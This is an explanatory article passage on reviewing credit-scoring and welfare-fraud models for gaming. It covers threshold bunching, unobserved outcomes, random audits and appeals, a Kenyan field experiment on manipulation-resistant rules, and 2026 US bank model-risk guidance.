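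Amsterdam's experience is probably better evidence for putting the burden of proof on the operator than for a general ban. The city believed it could prove the model's worth, tried to, and couldn't. A bank that can't answer most of the questions in the table is in a worse position than Amsterdam was before its pilot.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Testers can see within seconds whether an attack on a chatbot worked, but a loan may take years to go bad. By the time a bank learns that last year's borrowers are defaulting more often than their scores predicted, brokers may have moved on to another way of gaming the scores. Early signs such as a missed first payment arrive sooner, but they are themselves proxies for default.

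Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a welfare office doesn't find out about fraud in applications that nobody investigated. If investigators check only high-scoring applications, the model can look successful even if it is useless.

Suppose they check 200 applications with high scores and find problems in 40, or 20 per cent. Somebody then checks 200 applications at random from the rest and finds problems in 36, or 18 per cent. The model has done little better than chance, and one set of people has come under suspicion for no good reason. Without the second check, the first result could look like success, and every new round of training would repeat the pattern, because the training data would cover only the kinds of people the model had already flagged.

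### Testing changes that people could really make

A program can easily find input changes that make a scoring model give the wrong score. Many will be useless, such as making the applicant ten years older or adding a decade of repayments at another bank. Reviewers get more realistic results by noting, for each change, who could make it, how much money or effort it would take, and whether it affects the real risk.

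| Change | Cost | Real risk of default | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant pays off a credit card | High | Probably falls | Later repayment records |
| The applicant moves a debt elsewhere for a week | Low | Stays the same | Average balance over several months |
| A broker picks a safer-sounding job title | Very low | Stays the same | Compare job titles between brokers |
| An employee re-enters income until the score passes | Very low | Stays the same | Count repeat submissions for each employee |

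The team can then take, say, 500 past applications that scored between 550 and 599, make each change on a copy of the system, and count how many would cross 600. An easy change that moves 200 applicants past that threshold is a much bigger problem than a difficult one that moves 300, if the difficult one makes them better borrowers.

This test shows what applicants could do, and the distribution of real scores can show whether they are doing it. In the worked example, everyone between 550 and 600 would move, leaving a gap below the threshold and a pile at 600. Real applicants make mistakes and differ in how easily they can raise their scores, so a reviewer would expect a dip instead of an empty gap, and a smaller bump instead of the pile. Plotting scores in narrow bands is one of the best early checks in a short review because it takes a few minutes and needs no data on defaults.

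A bump can appear without gaming. Borrowers who know the threshold may have improved their finances just enough to reach it, or staff may have corrected genuine errors only in borderline cases. Plotting the scores separately for each broker and branch helps tell these explanations apart from gaming, as does comparing them with scores from before the threshold became known. The absence of a bump is only weak evidence that no gaming occurred, especially where every extra point raises the payment, as in Medicare.

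### Random checks and appeals

Random checks let reviewers see outcomes that the model's decisions would otherwise hide, and they also make gaming less attractive. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats audit risk as a tool that earlier work on strategic classification had neglected. Checks deter more people when cheating also carries a penalty. In the loan example, suppose the bank checks one application in ten, always detects a false change, and refuses the loan if it finds one. The expected benefit of cheating falls from 100 to 90, so people above 555 will still cheat. If the bank also imposes a penalty worth 300, the expected benefit falls to 60, and only people above 570 will cheat.

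Penalties can do harm if a check is wrong, or if a broker changed the form without telling the applicant. Checks also take up honest people's time. A welfare office could keep random checks short and investigate fully only when a short check finds something. Similarly, a bank that wants to learn about people below the threshold could offer small loans to a few of them at random, but it should exclude anyone whom a default would seriously hurt.

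Appeals provide information that neither scores nor audits contain. An applicant may know, for example, that the bank has mixed up two people with the same name. Reviewers can test the appeals process by appealing a known error in a test account and timing how long it takes for a person who can change the decision to look at it.

The number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. People who wrongly got a loan won't appeal, and many who were wrongly refused one don't know why or can't spare the time. Brokers may also game appeals by learning which explanations staff accept, so it makes sense to check a sample of successful appeals in the same way as other applications.

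### A field experiment in Kenya

Developers could build a better rule from the start if they knew how hard each change is to make. *Strategic Classification* takes this difficulty as given, whereas *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) measured it in a field experiment in Kenya, where some lenders use phone data to decide who gets a small digital loan.

The researchers gave participants a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them according to their behaviour. They varied the payments to estimate how hard it was to change each kind of behaviour. They then compared ordinary prediction rules with rules that accounted for this difficulty, generally by relying less on behaviour that people can easily change. When participants knew how the rules worked, the rules that accounted for difficulty performed better.

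This is better evidence than a simulation because people were trying to earn real money. It suggests that a lender can reveal more of its rule without making it useless. But the participants were responding to an experiment, and a hard trick can become easy once somebody sells an app that automates it. A bank that used this method would need to measure periodically how hard the tricks are, and a short review could at least ask when it last did so.

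### Independent challenge at banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. They also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still covers conventional scoring models.

RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the guidance as emphasising "effective independent challenge". In practice, this means people who didn't build the model, and don't depend on its success, question its assumptions and can get it changed. An adversarial review fits here because a reviewer playing a broker or a loan officer will ask questions that don't come up when comparing predicted and actual defaults.

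The regulators leave banks a lot of freedom. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, stated that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). But KPMG (2026) notes that regulators can still criticise a bank when poor management of its models contributes to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

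A smaller bank probably won't have a separate validation team. It could ask someone from its fraud or collections department, who already knows how borrowers and brokers behave, to spend a day trying to get a bad application past the model. That person should report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on how many loans the bank makes.
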